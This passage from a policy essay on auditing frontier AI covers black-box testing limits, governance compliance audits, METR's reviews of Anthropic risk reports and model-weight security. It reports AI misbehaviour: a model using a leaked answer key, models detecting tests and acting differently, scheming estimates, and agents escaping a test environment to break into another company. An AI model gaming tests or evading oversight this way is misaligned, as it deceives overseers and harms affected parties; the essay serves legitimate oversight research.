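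Black-box access also makes it hard to find the cause of a failure. A model's own explanation is a poor guide because language models tend not to describe their reasoning faithfully. A developer who knows only which prompts failed can train the model on those examples and leave the underlying problem in place. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which further training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely removed a model's safety measures. Evaluators cannot test for this weakness through an ordinary chat window.

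Outsiders can still use some of the strongest attacks. They can develop a prompt using the internals of an open model and then try it on a closed one. Casper and colleagues report that this worked against GPT-4 and Claude 2. They also concede that researchers cannot yet analyse the internals of large models thoroughly. Inside access therefore gives an auditor more ways to look for problems, but does not yet let her prove there are none.

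*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit. It adds that the method works for any kind of model, carries fewer security risks than deeper access, and lets an auditor look for problems before they have harmed anyone. The two papers are compatible, since black-box access can be necessary for an audit without being sufficient.

### When more queries can replace access

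Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested the objection experimentally. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how far each one could see into the model, how many queries it could make, and how large it was. The answer depended on the task:

- **Fairness.** The auditor estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 in most settings, and deeper access by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a property of the outputs, so seeing enough outputs is sufficient.
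- **Faked answers.** The auditor had to notice when a developer passed off the model's response to a different input as the real one. With only the model's yes-or-no predictions, it did no better than chance, however many queries it made.
- **Lies.** The auditor judged whether replies from four language models were lies, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no internal data, and 0.92 with 100 transcripts and a view of one internal layer.

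The result on faked answers is a problem for a private evaluator, who usually has to trust that Larkfield has connected her to the model it says it has. If the model is on sale, she can open an ordinary customer account so that Larkfield doesn't know which queries are hers. Before release, she needs other evidence that she is testing the right model.

Even with all the data and every layer, the lie detectors averaged only 0.67 on new types of lie, compared with 0.99 on the type they had trained on. The experiments on fairness and faked answers used very small models with five inputs, so the figures show which resource matters for which question, but not how many queries an audit of a chat assistant would need.

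### Weak effort and leaked answers

A low score can mean that the tester did not get the model to perform at its best, a task researchers call elicitation. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* explains that evaluators with three weeks or less usually have to rely on basic prompting and existing benchmarks. They have no time to build tools suited to the model or repeat tests that broke down. A determined user who has months with the released model may get more out of it than the evaluators did.

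A high score can be misleading too. If a benchmark's questions or answers were in the model's training data, the benchmark is contaminated, and the model may be relying on memory instead of solving the problems. A model can also find the answers during the test. Vishwarupe and colleagues recount a case that Anthropic described in March 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 was taking BrowseComp, a test of web research. The model guessed from the oddly specific questions which benchmark they came from, found the answer key and used it.

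Secret questions are a partial remedy. Every question the evaluator sends through the API reaches the developer's servers, so it stays secret after the first test only if the developer agrees not to keep or train on it. New questions also become too easy as models improve. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and 100 per cent on ExploitBench, so neither test can measure much further progress. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude from METR's tests of public models that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

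Models with high benchmark scores do not always do well at real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two models at the top of Epoch's own capabilities index.

### Models that recognise a test

Many models can detect that they are being tested, and some then behave differently. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, Anthropic found signs of such recognition in a model's internal activity on about 26 per cent of problems from a programming benchmark and in 16 per cent of cases in a test of destructive coding, but in under 1 per cent of real conversations. A black-box tester cannot see this activity and has to rely on the model's own remarks. In one test of Claude Opus 4.7's alignment, the model said in about 9 per cent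 of transcripts that it might be in a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found such remarks extremely rare in its own tests and treats their count as a lower bound on how often models recognise a test.

Evaluators may be losing a sign that a model has recognised who is asking. Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks while varying who seemed to be asking. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that models answered somewhat more cautiously when the person appeared to work at an AI company. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones do not.

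Researchers disagree about how much a model's recognising a test changes the results. Transluce found differences that were small on average, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as before. But OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found that suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation made it act covertly more often. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises earlier work in which the effect varied between models in both size and direction, so an evaluator cannot apply a standard correction. At least one outside evaluator has declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

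Vishwarupe and colleagues show how a model's recognition that it is being tested can reverse a conclusion. Suppose a model schemes in 5 per cent of test cases and the developer's limit is 10 per cent. If other evidence suggests that the test setting suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the estimated rate in real use is 5 + 20 = 25 per cent, far over the limit, even though the model passes the test. Averaging over more tests cannot reveal this difference between tests and real use.

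An evaluator without inside access can check whether a model behaves differently when tested by giving it the same task twice, once as a test and once as an ordinary request. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides a tool that measures how easily models identify a given benchmark as a test, so the evaluator can replace the most obvious tasks first. Some tasks exist only as tests, so they have no ordinary version to compare. OpenAI also uses samples of real use to simulate how people will use a new model, but an outsider cannot do this unless the company shares that data.

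### The tested model and the model in use

Black-box evaluators have often received a model only shortly before its public release, by which time the company's staff may have been using it for months. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. In 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Apollo, the problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees. It is taking steps to become such an evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its point about timing is still valid.

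The drawback of testing earlier is that the developer may keep changing the model. METR (2026) tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 through an API and recorded its observations on 23 September. Anthropic published them with the model's documentation in November. METR's main finding was that the model was a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based this finding partly on a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. METR gives its broader view in a later assessment, which drew on much more internal information.

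An evaluator's report should therefore identify the version she tested. If Larkfield later changes the model or its filter, someone has to decide whether the old result still applies, and an outsider may not know about the change.

### Which claims the results support

Defenders of black-box testing usually argue that the failures it finds are real. If the evaluator gets a working answer to a dangerous question from the released assistant, Larkfield cannot dismiss the result by saying that the evaluator lacked access to the weights. One confirmed example refutes a claim that the assistant never gives such answers.

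| Claim in an audit report | What black-box tests can contribute |
|---|---|
| The model can do this dangerous task | Proof, if the success is genuine |
| The model scores above the limit in the developer's safety framework | Good evidence, if the interval lies above the limit and the answers have not leaked |
| The model scores below the limit | Weak evidence, unless testers tried hard and the model did not hold back |
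| Fewer than one ordinary use in 1,000 goes wrong | Good evidence, if the trials are independent, typical and not recognisable as tests |
| The model cannot do the task | Only that these testers did not succeed |
| No attacker can get past the safeguards | Only that these attacks failed |

An evaluator needs to check even a model's successes. Claude Opus 4.6 got its BrowseComp answers from the answer key, so its score did not measure how well it could do research. When the test is for a dangerous ability, a specialist has to confirm that the model's answer would work, and in some fields that confirmation is itself sensitive.

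Black-box tests are therefore most useful as a warning. If a safety framework requires more safeguards once a model crosses a threshold, a private evaluator can use these tests to show that the model has crossed it. A developer that wants to justify a release with a low score needs more evidence, such as tests without the filter or an examination of the model's internals.

### Accounts, deadlines and legal protection

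Even the tests that suit outsiders are hard to run without the developer's cooperation. An evaluator who probes for dangerous answers sends the same requests as an attacker, so Larkfield's monitoring may close her account. Companies have reasons to be strict because, as Goyal and colleagues note, people can use an API to extract training data or train a rival model on the answers. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reports that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats.

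Rate limits, which cap the number of queries in a given period, restrict how many trials the evaluator can run. At 100 queries an hour, 3,000 trials take 30 hours. Lowering the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers to 0.001 per cent, or 100 in ten million uses, requires 300,000 trials, which would take 125 days.

A private evaluator may have only a few days to test a model before release. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* reports that outside evaluators had a week each with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Replication also takes time after release, and a second team cannot repeat a test if the company has withdrawn the version that was tested.

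In 2024 Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbour" for people who test models in good faith. Developers would promise not to sue them or suspend their accounts for the testing. Researchers need both promises, because even one who is safe from a lawsuit can't test a model without an account. To make it harder for attackers to claim the same protection, a company or public authority could require testers to register in advance, report their findings to the developer first and leave working attacks out of their publications.

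A firm that Larkfield hires can get written permission in its contract, so a safe harbour would matter most to evaluators whom no developer has invited. These evaluators can choose their own questions and publish the answers without a client's approval.

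## What does a governance audit check, and can private firms do it?

Stein and colleagues would leave governance audits to private firms under public oversight, because auditors in other industries already have suitable methods and a leak would do the public little harm. Both reasons hold when auditors check whether people followed a procedure, but they are weaker when auditors have to judge how dangerous a model is. Developers have made some promises that nobody can check without making that judgement.

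### What the auditor looks at

The auditor usually starts from the developer's safety framework. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, report that twelve companies had published one by May 2025. She reads it together with the company's internal rules to answer questions such as these:

- Which test results oblige the company to act, and who decides that a model has reached them?
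- Who may approve a release, and can anyone overrule a refusal?
- Whom must staff tell when a safeguard fails, how quickly, and who can take the model offline?
- Do the rules cover models that only the company's own staff use?
- Can an employee who believes the company has broken its rules tell the board or an outside body without risking her job?

Internal use of AI models is easy to overlook if the company wrote its framework with public releases in mind. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came from a project in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information and more editorial independence than it had in earlier work. METR wants outsiders to periodically assess the risks of internal use at every developer.

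### From promises to a report

Many promises in a framework are too general to test as they stand, so the auditor first needs criteria. For example, a company may promise to keep a safety case (the structured argument that a model is safe) accurate after release. Homewood and colleagues break this promise down into controls that a reviewer can mark yes or no, such as whether the company has named two people to monitor the safety case, reviews the threats every quarter, and holds a meeting after each release. Marking the original promise directly takes less work, but two reviewers may then reach different verdicts on the same facts. A reviewer can also grade how mature each process is on a five-level scale, though this takes more preparation and goes beyond what compliance requires.

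The auditor next requests documents. Organisation charts, board minutes and signed statements show how the company intends to govern itself. Approval emails and request tickets show whether staff used the procedures. For stronger evidence, the auditor can attend meetings, follow a piece of work from start to finish, and read system logs. Each successive kind of evidence takes more of the company's staff time and exposes more confidential material.

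The auditor also interviews staff. Some will hold back because they fear retaliation, have signed confidentiality agreements, or stand to gain financially from a release. Homewood and colleagues suggest private interviews, anonymous surveys and protection for whistleblowers. They also cite research from other fields in which employees told auditors about problems they had kept from senior management, so an outsider may learn things the company's leaders don't know.

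The auditor then checks a sample of actual decisions. Suppose Larkfield changed its safety filter 40 times in a year, and staff skipped the required approval four times. If the auditor picks ten changes at random, the chance that she misses all four is

(30/40) × (29/39) × (28/38) × (27/37) ≈ 30 per cent.

With 20 changes the chance falls to about 5 per cent. Sampling therefore works for frequent decisions and widespread lapses, but it can easily miss a single bad decision. A developer releases few major models a year, so the auditor should examine every one.

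The reviewer grades her findings and shows management a draft report. Management can correct factual errors and should state what it will fix and by when. The company may then publish nothing, announce that a review took place, or release a summary or a detailed report. Homewood and colleagues note that a summary is less open to bias if the reviewer writes it. The company also has to decide whether to delay releases until it has fixed the problems. Even in the most demanding of their three packages, the company delays only certain actions, and only until it complies in key areas.

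In the minimal package that Homewood and colleagues offer as a feasible first step, an accounting firm reads high-level documents once, at a time the company chooses. The company then announces that the review happened, without committing itself to any change. Customers would learn almost nothing about safety from the announcement of such a "third-party review".

### One release at Larkfield

Suppose Larkfield promises in its framework to release a model only after running a named pathogen test on it and having the chief risk officer sign the result. The auditor examines one release.

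The auditor begins with the release log, which contains a digital fingerprint of the exact version that went to customers. The test log should contain the same fingerprint, a complete set of answers and an earlier date. The approval ticket should come from the chief risk officer's own account, include that test result and be timestamped before the release. The auditor confirms that the officer held the post that day, asks what the officer saw before signing, and asks the engineer who ran the test to demonstrate it. Finally, the auditor asks to see what happens when someone tries to release a model without a signature.

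No single item would be enough. The signature proves that the officer approved something, but only the matching fingerprints show that it was the model customers use.

| What the auditor finds | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The officer approved the right result in time, but by email instead of in the release system | Minor | She made the decision as promised, and only the filing is wrong |
| Two of 300 answers are missing, and the score would be under the limit either way | Minor | The gap cannot change the outcome |
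| The officer signed the day after the release | Serious | She could no longer prevent it |
| Engineers tested an earlier version and then trained the model further | Serious | The score does not describe the released model |
| The release system accepts a model without a signature | Serious, even if this release was in order | Staff can bypass the officer next time |

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) grades issues by their effect on the report's main conclusion. An issue is minor if it is very unlikely to change that conclusion, significant if it adds meaningful uncertainty, and critical if it is likely to affect the conclusion itself. By this standard, the late signature at Larkfield would be critical, because the auditor could no longer conclude that the company had complied.

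### Compliance and adequacy need different skills

Larkfield's engineers also used a stronger model for months before any release. If the framework covers only releases, a compliance auditor has no breach to report. Someone assessing adequacy would ask whether a model should be used internally for months without a pathogen test, whether the test measures real help to a beginner, and whether the limit is low enough.

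Accounting firms, including the Big Four (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte), already do most of what the compliance audit requires. They trace statements back to their sources, check who had authority to approve a transaction, choose samples, and keep clients' files confidential. But these skills don't equip them to judge whether a certain score on a virology test is dangerous. Homewood and colleagues rate six kinds of firm on the skills and standing that a compliance review needs.

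| Type of firm | AI expertise | Risk management | Compliance reviews | Public reputation | Handling sensitive information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four accountants | Low | High | High | High | High |
| AI evaluation firms | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Consultancies | Low | High | Low | Medium | High |
| AI audit firms | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Security audit firms | Low | High | Medium | Medium | High |
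| Law firms | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |

These ratings are judgements, not measurements, but the pattern is plausible. The firms that know most about advanced AI have done the fewest compliance reviews, and the reverse is true of accounting firms. Homewood and colleagues therefore suggest that an accounting firm lead the review and subcontract the technical questions to an evaluation firm. But each firm can then blame the other for a missed problem.

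Consultancies are also entering the field. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Accenture evaluators would work inside Anthropic, with access comparable to an employee's. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the partnership, which may make up for the low AI expertise that Homewood and colleagues ascribe to consultancies in general. The tasks range from testing models to verifying that Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, so one firm would do both technical and compliance work.

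### Certificates for management systems

Private firms already certify part of AI governance. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's AI management system, which is its procedures for identifying and handling the risks of its AI. A certificate means that an outside auditor has examined these procedures and found that they meet the standard. According to the think tank CEPA, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all hold certificates.

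An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a company's procedures, not the safety of its products. According to Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001*, the standard does not mandate specific AI controls. Larkfield could therefore set its limit on the pathogen test at 50 per cent or at 90 per cent, and a customer could not learn which from the certificate alone. The scope of Google's certification is its cloud platform, Workspace and the Gemini app. A reader worried about unreleased models needs to check whether a certificate covers them.

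The standard does show that a private market can organise this kind of audit. A companion standard sets rules on certifiers' competence and impartiality, according to *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*, a summary by the standards distributor iTeh. The rules add to the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. Public authorities could build on these rules instead of writing their own, provided they also specify what a developer's procedures have to achieve.

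### What reviewers found in Anthropic's risk reports

Certifiers have focused less on adequacy, but METR has reviewed several of the reports in which Anthropic argues that its models pose little risk. These reviews are closer to adequacy assessments than to compliance audits, because they mostly test an argument about risk rather than whether staff followed a rule. METR once published a note, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, to correct the impression that it was an auditor.

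For the earliest review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR worked from redacted and unredacted drafts, along with other material. For *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, METR also saw an unredacted report. It found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places.

METR was more critical of a section in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, who had to say whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR received the survey questions, some results of internal monitoring and answers to its own questions. It found several problems:

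- The lowest probability that employees could choose was "less than 50 per cent". An employee who chose it might have meant 1 per cent or 49.
- Five employees at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic went back to them but not to the others, which could have pushed the results towards lower risk.
- Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. In fact one of the five never answered the question directly, and the other 15 participants put the chance below 50 per cent after the follow-up.
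- Anthropic argued only that the model could not fully automate research. METR objected that a model could speed up research dangerously while people still chose its direction.

These findings required different skills. An accountant could have caught the miscounted answer by comparing Anthropic's sentence with the employees' replies, and a survey specialist could have criticised the answer options. The objection about partial automation required knowledge of how AI research works. METR judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish that the risk was very low, but agreed with that conclusion based on its own measurements of the model and months of public use. A general audit firm with only Anthropic's evidence could have rejected the argument, but would have had little basis for saying how large the risk was. Even METR did not look deeply into whether automation would reach AI research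 before other dangerous fields, because it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity.

The review also included something like a management response. METR began the review on 6 March 2026, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and finished two versions on 27 April. One assessed the report as it stood, while the other took account of corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make and left out the complaint about the miscounted answer. Publishing both let readers see what the review had changed. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it made no redactions.

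Anthropic kept that veto over a later, lighter review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the internal version of the company's August report. Anthropic again redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

### When compliance depends on what a model can do

In November 2026, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had given METR much more access for this review, sharing a private version of its August report and extensive internal data. METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

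Whether a company has crossed its own threshold is a compliance question that an auditor cannot settle from approval tickets. METR staff spent months studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, using training data, internal test scores and staff interviews, but their estimate was still imprecise. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises their finding as capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. If a company had promised to act when progress doubled, an auditor with this estimate could not say for certain whether the company had kept its promise.

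METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also weakens the claim that governance audits involve little sensitive information. It reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, but readers have to take much of its reasoning on trust.

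A private reviewer who holds such material also becomes a target for attackers. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. Attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

By Stein and colleagues' criteria, an audit of a capability threshold can be quite different from an audit of release approvals. The threshold audit has no standard procedure, the risk is uncertain, and the evidence may be worth stealing. A specialist private body can do the work, as METR did, but under the three-step rule a public authority would appoint that body or take part in the audit. The case for letting developers hire an ordinary audit firm is much stronger for audits of release approvals.

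### Vague rules and good paperwork

Critics can object that compliance audits reward developers for paperwork. A company writes its own rules, so it can promise little and pass the audit by keeping its word. Homewood and colleagues warn that a review may become a box-ticking exercise when commitments are vague enough to cover almost any behaviour. They quote Anthropic's 2025 framework, which says the company "may also solicit external expert input" before its final decisions. Anthropic would comply whether or not it asked anyone. A developer that expects an audit even has a reason to replace firm commitments with vague ones.

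Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, takes the criticism further. She argues that developers' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. She wants outsiders to investigate the risks themselves and publish as much evidence as possible, so that other scientists can judge both the developer and the evaluator. The November redactions show how hard that is in practice. Her criticism has less force against simple procedural promises, such as a promise that an officer will sign before a release, because these are precise even if the science behind the test is unsettled.

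One remedy is to require minimum content. Homewood and colleagues favour if-then commitments, which state what action a given result will trigger. Larkfield would have to state the test, the limit, who decides, what happens above the limit and whether the rule covers internal models. Reviewers could list every promise that is too vague to check, which would press the company to rewrite them. A legislature can set the minimum, and Illinois already requires audits by law. A precise rule can still be a bad one, so Brundage and colleagues insist on meaningful safety and security standards, with strong incentives for companies to comply.

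The other remedy is to check what people and systems did, not only what the documents describe. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's report, draws attention to an eleven-month gap in a classifier (software that screens for dangerous content) that Anthropic had not noticed earlier. An auditor who read only the policy would probably have missed the gap too, but comparing the policy with system logs from a few random days would have had a good chance of revealing it. Reviewers can also attack a safeguard to see whether it works. A METR staff member spent three weeks on Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

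Staff who know that an auditor will read their messages may move sensitive discussions elsewhere, leaving records that look orderly but are incomplete. An auditor who works inside the company for months has a better chance of hearing about decisions that were never recorded. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. There is still no standard for what such evaluators may see or how they should report it, as Anthropic acknowledged when it announced the partnership with Accenture.

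## What does a security audit check, and where does private provision stop?

Larkfield's governance auditor can confirm that the company has a rule about who may copy its models, but a security auditor has to find out whether a thief could copy one anyway. The answer depends on who the thief is. Private firms have long experience of checking companies' defences against criminals but know much less about what a determined state can do.

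### What there is to steal

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, explains why weights need the most protection. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copied the weights would avoid that cost and could run the model for an estimated half a cent or less per 750 words, and the developer could not take the copy back.

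Training methods are harder to guard than model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same approach to the techniques and design know-how that make models better. A developer can restrict access to the large file that holds the weights, but know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and an engineer can reveal some of it in a short conversation.

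A developer also holds its users' conversations and files, and runs the systems that train and release its models. An intruder who can alter those systems could tamper with a model without stealing anything. RAND's 2024 study covers only the theft of weights, so a good rating on its scale does not mean that users' data is safe or that nobody has changed the model.

### From amateurs to states

RAND defines five security levels by the attackers that each should be able to stop.

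| Security level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person for several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person for several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Cybercrime group or insider | Ten people for several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency, ordinary operation | 100 people for a year, up to $10 million |
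| 5 | Most capable states, top-priority operation | 1,000 people for years, up to $1 billion |

RAND listed 38 ways to gain access to model weights and asked experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible each was for each kind of attacker. It generally assigns a defence to the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for the attack it blocks. Eight of the 38 are probably feasible only for attackers at levels 4 and 5, so a company can be well protected against criminals and still have no defence against those eight.

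The levels rest on judgement. RAND interviewed 32 experts, who agreed much more about criminals than about states. The experts scored the chance that a single operation succeeds, so their scores understate the danger from a state that tries repeatedly.

Not all developers aim for the top of this scale. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, its framework covered criminal groups and corporate spies but excluded state programmes that specifically target the company. A compliance auditor could therefore find Anthropic fully compliant without considering the attackers at level 5.

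Standard setters have started to specify what that level requires. The first revision of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), developed with leading AI developers and government partners, came out in May. It concentrates on measures that a company must plan years ahead, such as buildings and hardware. Later revisions are to show how existing government requirements for highly sensitive systems fit in, so an auditor could not yet use the first as a complete checklist.

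### How the auditor works

Suppose Larkfield claims level 3 security, which means that its weights are safe from organised criminals and disloyal employees. The auditor first looks for every copy of the weights, because a copy she doesn't know about could make the rest of her work irrelevant. The speaker in FAR.AI's talk *Security* says that developers sometimes still store weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though he expects them to keep weights only in data centres in future.

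She then compares the company's rules with its systems. Larkfield's policy allows 20 people to read the weights, but the access list has 23 accounts, three of which belong to people who have left. She checks how quickly staff install security updates, visits the data centre, reads the contracts with suppliers who maintain the equipment, and asks how the company vets people before giving them access. She has to look beyond the computer network because RAND's experts agreed that insiders are a significant risk.

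Some controls have a number she can check. Larkfield's weights take up 2 terabytes, and the company limits traffic leaving the servers to 1 megabyte a second. A full copy would take

2,000,000 megabytes / 1 megabyte per second = 2,000,000 seconds ≈ 23 days,

which gives security staff time to notice. Anthropic described a limit of this kind in May 2025. The same limit would do nothing to protect a training method that fits in one email.

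The auditor can read the settings to confirm that the limit exists, but not that it would stop a thief. To test that, testers need permission to try to move a harmless dummy file out of the same servers while the security staff, unaware of the test, work as usual. If the staff ignore the alarm, the limit does not protect Larkfield.

A check of controls covers everything on the auditor's list, including rarely used doors and accounts, but it can miss a weakness that isn't on the list. Testers who try to break in may find that weakness, but, as with black-box tests of a model, failing to find one is only weak evidence that none exists.

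Stein and colleagues estimate that the tests in a cybersecurity audit would occupy two to five people for a month, and that judging the results would occupy one to three people for another month. Tests on this scale can realistically imitate an attack by a small criminal group, but they poorly imitate one by 1,000 people who work for years with tools the testers have never seen.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want auditors to state the assumptions each finding depends on. If Larkfield moves its weights to a new data centre, a finding about the old one should lapse automatically.

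### What private firms sell

Companies already buy several kinds of security assurance, mostly to satisfy business customers.

| Product | Who does the work | What it attests |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report, type 1 | Licensed accountants | On a given date, the company had suitably designed controls |
| SOC 2 report, type 2 | Licensed accountants | The controls also worked over a period, usually several months |
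| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | Accredited certification body | The company has a system for finding and treating information security risks |
| Penetration test report | Security testers | What these testers found, within agreed limits and time |
| AIUC-1 certificate | The standard's owner runs technical tests, and an outside assessor audits the controls | An AI agent and the company's controls over it met the standard |

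In a SOC 2 examination, accountants can examine security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The company describes the system that the report covers, so a customer has to check whether it includes the servers that hold the model weights. A company seeking an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate compares its security measures with a reference list of 93 controls and may leave out some of those controls if it gives reasons. Certifiers return every year and renew the certificate after three years. A penetration test is the only one of the older products in which someone always tries to break in.

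None of these products includes a standard assessment of whether a particular class of attacker could copy a model's weights. Larkfield could have a penetration test target the weights, but the report would not place the company on RAND's scale. Even if a type 2 report shows that Larkfield reviewed access rights every quarter, a criminal group might still break in between reviews.

AICPA, the accountants' institute that writes the SOC 2 criteria, proposed an update to them in October 2026. In *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, Umesh (2026) reports that the update would add points on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation and the handling of training data. Umesh does not list theft of model weights among the AI topics. If the institute approves the update, it will apply to work that starts on or after 31 December 2027, although auditors may adopt it earlier.

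The institute has also joined with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents, to offer a newer product (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). They describe it as the first comprehensive independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. It combines a SOC 2 examination with certification to AIUC-1, a security, safety and reliability standard. Testers repeat the technical tests every quarter, which makes it more responsive than an annual report.

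Private assessors already have much of the necessary organisation. Schellman, for example, sells SOC reports, ISO certifications, government cloud assessments and AIUC-1 audits, while BSI, a certification body, audits the operational controls for AIUC-1. AIUC itself accredits the auditors for the new standard, so the arrangement is less independent than it may look. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, welcomes the joint product but cautions that better methods do not guarantee a credible result if the assessor lacks expertise or independence. She knows the work, but she also has an interest in strict entry requirements because her company sells these assessments.

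AIUC-1 also covers the security of AI agents rather than the security of model weights. KPMG, which had its own AI agent certified, names Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable among the other holders. These companies mostly sell agents and applications. Their customers can use a certificate to judge how well an agent resists manipulation, but a thief can steal the underlying model's weights from its developer without using the agent.

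### Two public schemes with private assessors

The United States already uses private assessors under public rules to protect government information. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) covers defence contractors, and the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) covers cloud services that federal agencies use.

| | CMMC, level 2 | FedRAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Who accredits the assessors | The Cyber AB, a private body working with the Defense Department | A2LA, a private accreditation body |
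| Who assesses | A private firm that the contractor hires | Usually a private firm that the cloud company hires |
| Criteria | 110 government security requirements | Government controls, 410 of them at the High level |
| Who decides | The assessment firm issues the certificate | Traditionally, a federal agency decides whether to accept the remaining risk |

CMMC assessors read documents, interview staff and test systems. A contractor can receive a conditional pass with 88 of 110 points if the gaps are minor enough, and then has 180 days to close them. Government assessors examine a private firm's own security before it may assess anyone. The government may also reassess a contractor.

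The highest CMMC level, level 3, adds 24 requirements to protect against advanced attackers, including states. Only the Defense Department's own assessment centre may assess compliance with them, and a contractor must first pass the private assessment at level 2. In its 2024 rule, the department estimated that 76,598 organisations would need a private assessment and 1,487 a government one, a ratio of about 50 to 1.

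The argument for outside assessment came partly from experience with contractors who graded themselves. According to the US Justice Department, the contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104 in 2021, on a scale that runs from −203 to 110. A consultant told the company in 2022 that the right score was −142. MORSECORP paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle the case.

CMMC has taken a long time to build. The department published the first version in January 2020 and redesigned it in 2021, but the requirements entered new contracts only in November 2025. Mandatory private assessments were to become common a year later. Capacity is another difficulty. If 76,598 organisations each need a new certificate every three years, assessors must complete about 25,500 assessments a year. If 100 firms shared the work, each would have to complete 255 a year, or roughly one every working day. There are far fewer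 AI developers, so a shortage of this size is unlikely, but the years of preparation are a more worrying precedent.

FedRAMP leaves more of the final decision to the government, and companies have long complained about its cost and delays. In 2025 the programme introduced a faster route, FedRAMP 20x, which relies more on automated evidence and does not require an agency to sponsor the company first.

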